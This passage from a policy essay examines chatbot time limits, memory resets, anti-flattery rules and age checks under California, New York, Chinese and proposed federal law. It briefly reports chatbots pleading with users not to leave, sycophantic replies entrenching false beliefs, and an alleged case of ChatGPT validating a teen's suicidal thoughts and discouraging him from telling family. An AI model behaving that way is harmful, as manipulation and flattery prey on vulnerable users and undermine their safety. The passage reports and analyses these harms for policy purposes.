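| Rule | People at risk covered (of 700) | Others covered | Others per person at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap for everyone | 350 | 49,965 | 143 |
| Limit for anyone the detector flags | 560 | 9,993 | 18 |
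| Cap only for people the detector flags | 280 | 500 | 1.8 |

Combining the cap with the detector misses 420 of the 700 people at risk. The calculation that makes it look very efficient assumes that the detector's errors have nothing to do with how long people talk, but software that checks every message has more chances to make a mistake in a long conversation. If it wrongly flags one message in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18 per cent of healthy people who send 200 messages (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If everyone who exceeds the cap sends that many, the combined rule covers about 32 others for each person at risk.

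Some of the small models that Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues tested were much worse than this example, and existing detectors may be too. Errors also affect estimates of how many people are at risk. If the software behind a figure of 0.07 per cent wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of healthy users, most of the people it counted would be well.

Because most flags would be false alarms, a company should respond in a way that does little harm to someone who is well. The chatbot could stop flattering the user, suggest checking the idea with another person, or offer to continue in a new conversation. Locking the user out would do a healthy person much more harm. Flagging would still intrude on privacy, because the company has to search people's most intimate messages for signs of illness. The company could reduce this intrusion by keeping the results for a short time and using them only to choose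 a safer reply.

### California's laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. When a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default issue a reminder at least every three hours of continuing use. The reminder suggests a break and states that the chatbot is not human, but the minor can then continue the conversation.

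Its successor, SB 1119, goes much further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The text on GovBuddy sets these defaults for children from 1 July 2027:

- no more than one hour in a single continuous session;
- no more than two hours a day on all of a company's companion chatbots combined;
- no push notifications;
- no memory across conversations.

Only a parent can change these limits, and they stay in place if no parent's account is linked to the child's. The law sets no minimum gap between sessions, so a child could apparently take a very short break and start a second hour. In that case only the daily cap would limit use much, and it does not count time on other companies' chatbots.

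The memory rule has two exceptions. Information necessary for the child's safety does not count as memory, so a company could keep a warning sign while discarding the rest of a conversation. Children aged 16 or 17 may also return to a stored conversation after a break, provided that the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. Younger children would by default start again without the earlier context.

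SB 1119 regulates what chatbots say as well as the time spent using them. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks or from using excessive praise or flattery with children. The rule on breaks covers a behavior that De Freitas and colleagues found, in which a companion chatbot responds to a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay.

Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that SB 1119 repeals the earlier rules for minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that most of the new duties begin on 1 July. California appears to require no break reminders in the six months between those dates. After that, it will require "usage reminders" for children without specifying how often.

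### When a company doesn't know a user's age

Under SB 243, a company that did not know a user was a minor did not have to send reminders. SB 1119 removes this exception by requiring companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections for children.

Apps will usually get a user's age range from the phone or computer. Eichen and Leong describe how the operating system will collect a user's age when someone sets up an account, then signal to apps whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. A chatbot in a web browser may receive no such signal, and the company must then reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. Under the attorney general's proposed regulations, the company cannot rely on the user's word, but it can use facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without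 revealing anything else.

A company that gives everyone the protections for children must keep those defaults for each user until it actually knows that the user is an adult. An adult who refuses to prove her age could therefore be limited to two hours a day. A company can also exclude children altogether, as Character.AI has done for open-ended chat. A company that does this must still check ages, but it avoids the time limits, risk assessments and audits, so it has a reason to turn teenagers away rather than build a safer version for them.

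Age checks cause fewer needless interruptions than psychosis detectors because children are much more common than people with psychosis. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) cites a rate of 99.3 per cent for one company's facial age estimates of 13- to 17-year-olds. Suppose that 100,000 of a million users are minors, and that a check recognises 99.3 per cent of them but wrongly treats 5 per cent of adults as minors. A limit based on that check would cover 99,300 minors and 45,000 adults, or fewer than one adult for every two minors. That is still a lot of adults to ask for further proof, and nearly all the minors would be at no risk of a delusional spiral.

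### New York, other states and Congress

New York already requires companion chatbots to remind users of all ages every three hours that the chatbot is not human. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026. That law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets no time limit but bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors, including flattery, sycophancy, and any suggestion that the chatbot is human or has a personal relationship with the user.

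The text of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) also bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal matters if it comes from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago. This resembles a partial context reset after a night's sleep. But it might not clear a false theory about mathematics, which may not count as a personal matter.

Unlike California's rule, the New York clause has no exception for safety. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot may be unable to take them into account on Tuesday. If so, the clause would bar the kind of short safety note that could make a context reset less dangerous. The attorney general, who can issue rules to carry out the law, should address this problem first.

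| Law | Time | Memory | If the user's age is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Reminder every three hours for known minors | No limit | No reminder required |
| California, SB 1119 | One hour per session and two per day for children, by default | Off by default for children, except for safety and some other uses | Determine age or protect everyone |
| New York, first law | Notice every three hours for all users | No limit | Makes no difference |
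| New York, second law | No limit | No use of minors' personal matters from earlier sessions or after 12 hours | Treat the user as a minor |

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and some require repeated notices in long conversations. Ten had extra protections for minors, generally including tools for parents to manage screen time. Most of these protections apply only if a company knows, or should know, that a user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only where it is proportionate to the risk of sexual content.

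The CHATBOT Act, a bill in Congress, would require family accounts for children under 13 and set protective defaults that parents could adjust. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) lists limits on time and memory, on the grounds that long conversations increase the risk of "chatbot drift". This reasoning fits the evidence better than most, since GPT-5.4's replies got worse with longer histories in DelusionEval. But it supports limiting how much text the chatbot receives more than limiting the hours a child spends chatting.

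### China's rules

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the official text, they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the rules include a special mode for minors with time limits and parental controls, compulsory age verification, and a ban on offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Providers must also give extra safety guidance to elderly users, a group that American debates about time limits rarely mention.

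A draft of the rules covered adults as well as children. It would have required an alert after two consecutive hours of use, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*.

The Chinese definition depends on a service's emotional purpose, whereas California's depends on what a chatbot can do and so probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. A rule aimed at emotional companions could miss a case like that of Brooks, who was using a general assistant to discuss mathematics, even if the rule covered adults.

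### Parents, companies and critics

Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, supported SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, quotes them calling it "a serious and much needed step forward". Their family's lawsuit alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. If so, the harm came from what ChatGPT wrote, and a child could still read many such messages in two hours a day. The law's rules on crisis support, and on chatbots that discourage children from confiding in adults, address that harm more directly than its time limits do.

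OpenAI has supported legislation to protect children that it helped to write. Early in 2026 it joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in proposing a ballot measure on age checks, risk assessments, content, privacy and audits. Critics objected to the process and the substance, and one children's charity said the measure had "numerous loopholes". The two organisations put the measure on hold, and the bill SB 1119 built on its framework. The Assembly committee's analysis does not list OpenAI among the bill's supporters or opponents.

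TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. It argued that the time limits might suit some products but not the general assistants that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. This objection is strong because tutoring conversations are among the longest that ordinary users have, although a parent could raise the cap. TechNet also argued that nobody yet knew whether SB 243 was working. This objection is weaker because the annual reports that SB 243 requires deal with suicide prevention, so waiting for them would not have shown whether break reminders work.

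The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, opposes time limits set by government. Its analyst Ambrose calls them a blunt mandate that undermines parents and encourages age verification. She also says children can evade them with extra accounts. She would let companies decide whether to offer reminders, as streaming services do, and would give parents better controls.

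SB 1119 partly answers the point about parents, because it sets a default that they can change. Unlike an optional control, a default also protects children whose parents never open the settings. But where no parent links an account, the default becomes a fixed cap for teenagers whose parents are absent, uninterested or unsafe to ask. Ambrose's point about evasion is stronger, because children in China could easily borrow adults' accounts.

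Ambrose also warns legislators against making a scapegoat of sycophancy, since users prefer chatbots that affirm them. But people's preference for flattery doesn't make it safe. If sycophantic replies are the main cause of entrenched false beliefs, a law that limited only hours of use would leave that cause in place. Her complaint that the word is hard to define is more persuasive. New York's ban covers "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either, while California's covers praise "disproportionate to the context", which is only slightly clearer.

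### Age checks and privacy

Any limit that applies only to children requires a way to identify adults. Ambrose points out that identity checks make people reveal who they are, and that some adults have no government identification. OpenAI instead predicts age from signals such as how old an account is and when it is active. It asks adults it has wrongly classed as minors for a selfie. Most people therefore don't have to prove their age, but the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour.

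People have particular reason to want anonymity when they use a chatbot, because they tell it about illnesses, debts and affairs. New York tries to protect them by requiring companies to delete age data immediately after an age check, with exceptions for legal compliance. Companies must also offer more than one way to check age, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

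Ambrose proposes that parents mark a child's device as belonging to a minor, and that apps check for this mark. Adults would not have to do anything. California's age signal is similar but also covers adults and has a stricter fallback for browsers. But the voluntary mark protects only children whose parents set it.

Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, asked California to apply SB 1119 to users of all ages. That would remove the main reason to check ages, but only if the protections were mild enough for adults to accept. Many adults would object to a two-hour cap, though few would object to a chatbot that flattered them less or did not plead with them to stay. A company that wanted to exempt adults from the cap would have to start checking ages again.

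### Free-speech challenges

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government limits on speech, and Ambrose expects time limits to face lawsuits under it. One question is whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. The Assembly committee's staff follow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that an AI has no First Amendment rights but that restricting its output might violate people's rights. In a lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, a judge in Florida rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the case proceed. The parties then settled, so no higher court ruled on the point.

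That case concerned a company's liability for what its chatbot wrote. A time limit also stops users from asking questions and reading the answers, which they have a right to do. The committee's staff accept that children have a right to information, but doubt that courts will extend it to text from a machine designed to keep children engaged. Their argument is weaker when a teenager is asking for help with history homework.

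American courts usually judge time limits less strictly than bans on particular content, because time limits apply whatever the subject. The government must still show that the rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The parental override helps California meet that test, but capping adults who have not proved their age makes it harder to meet. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, a paper from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, notes that courts largely struck down the first American laws restricting access to online pornography, in the 1990s.

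The calculation for a million users could also matter in court, because it indicates how many people a cap would restrict for each one it might protect. A state would have to explain why it chose a cap over less restrictive measures, such as safer replies or a reminder. It would have no published trial of a chatbot time limit to cite.
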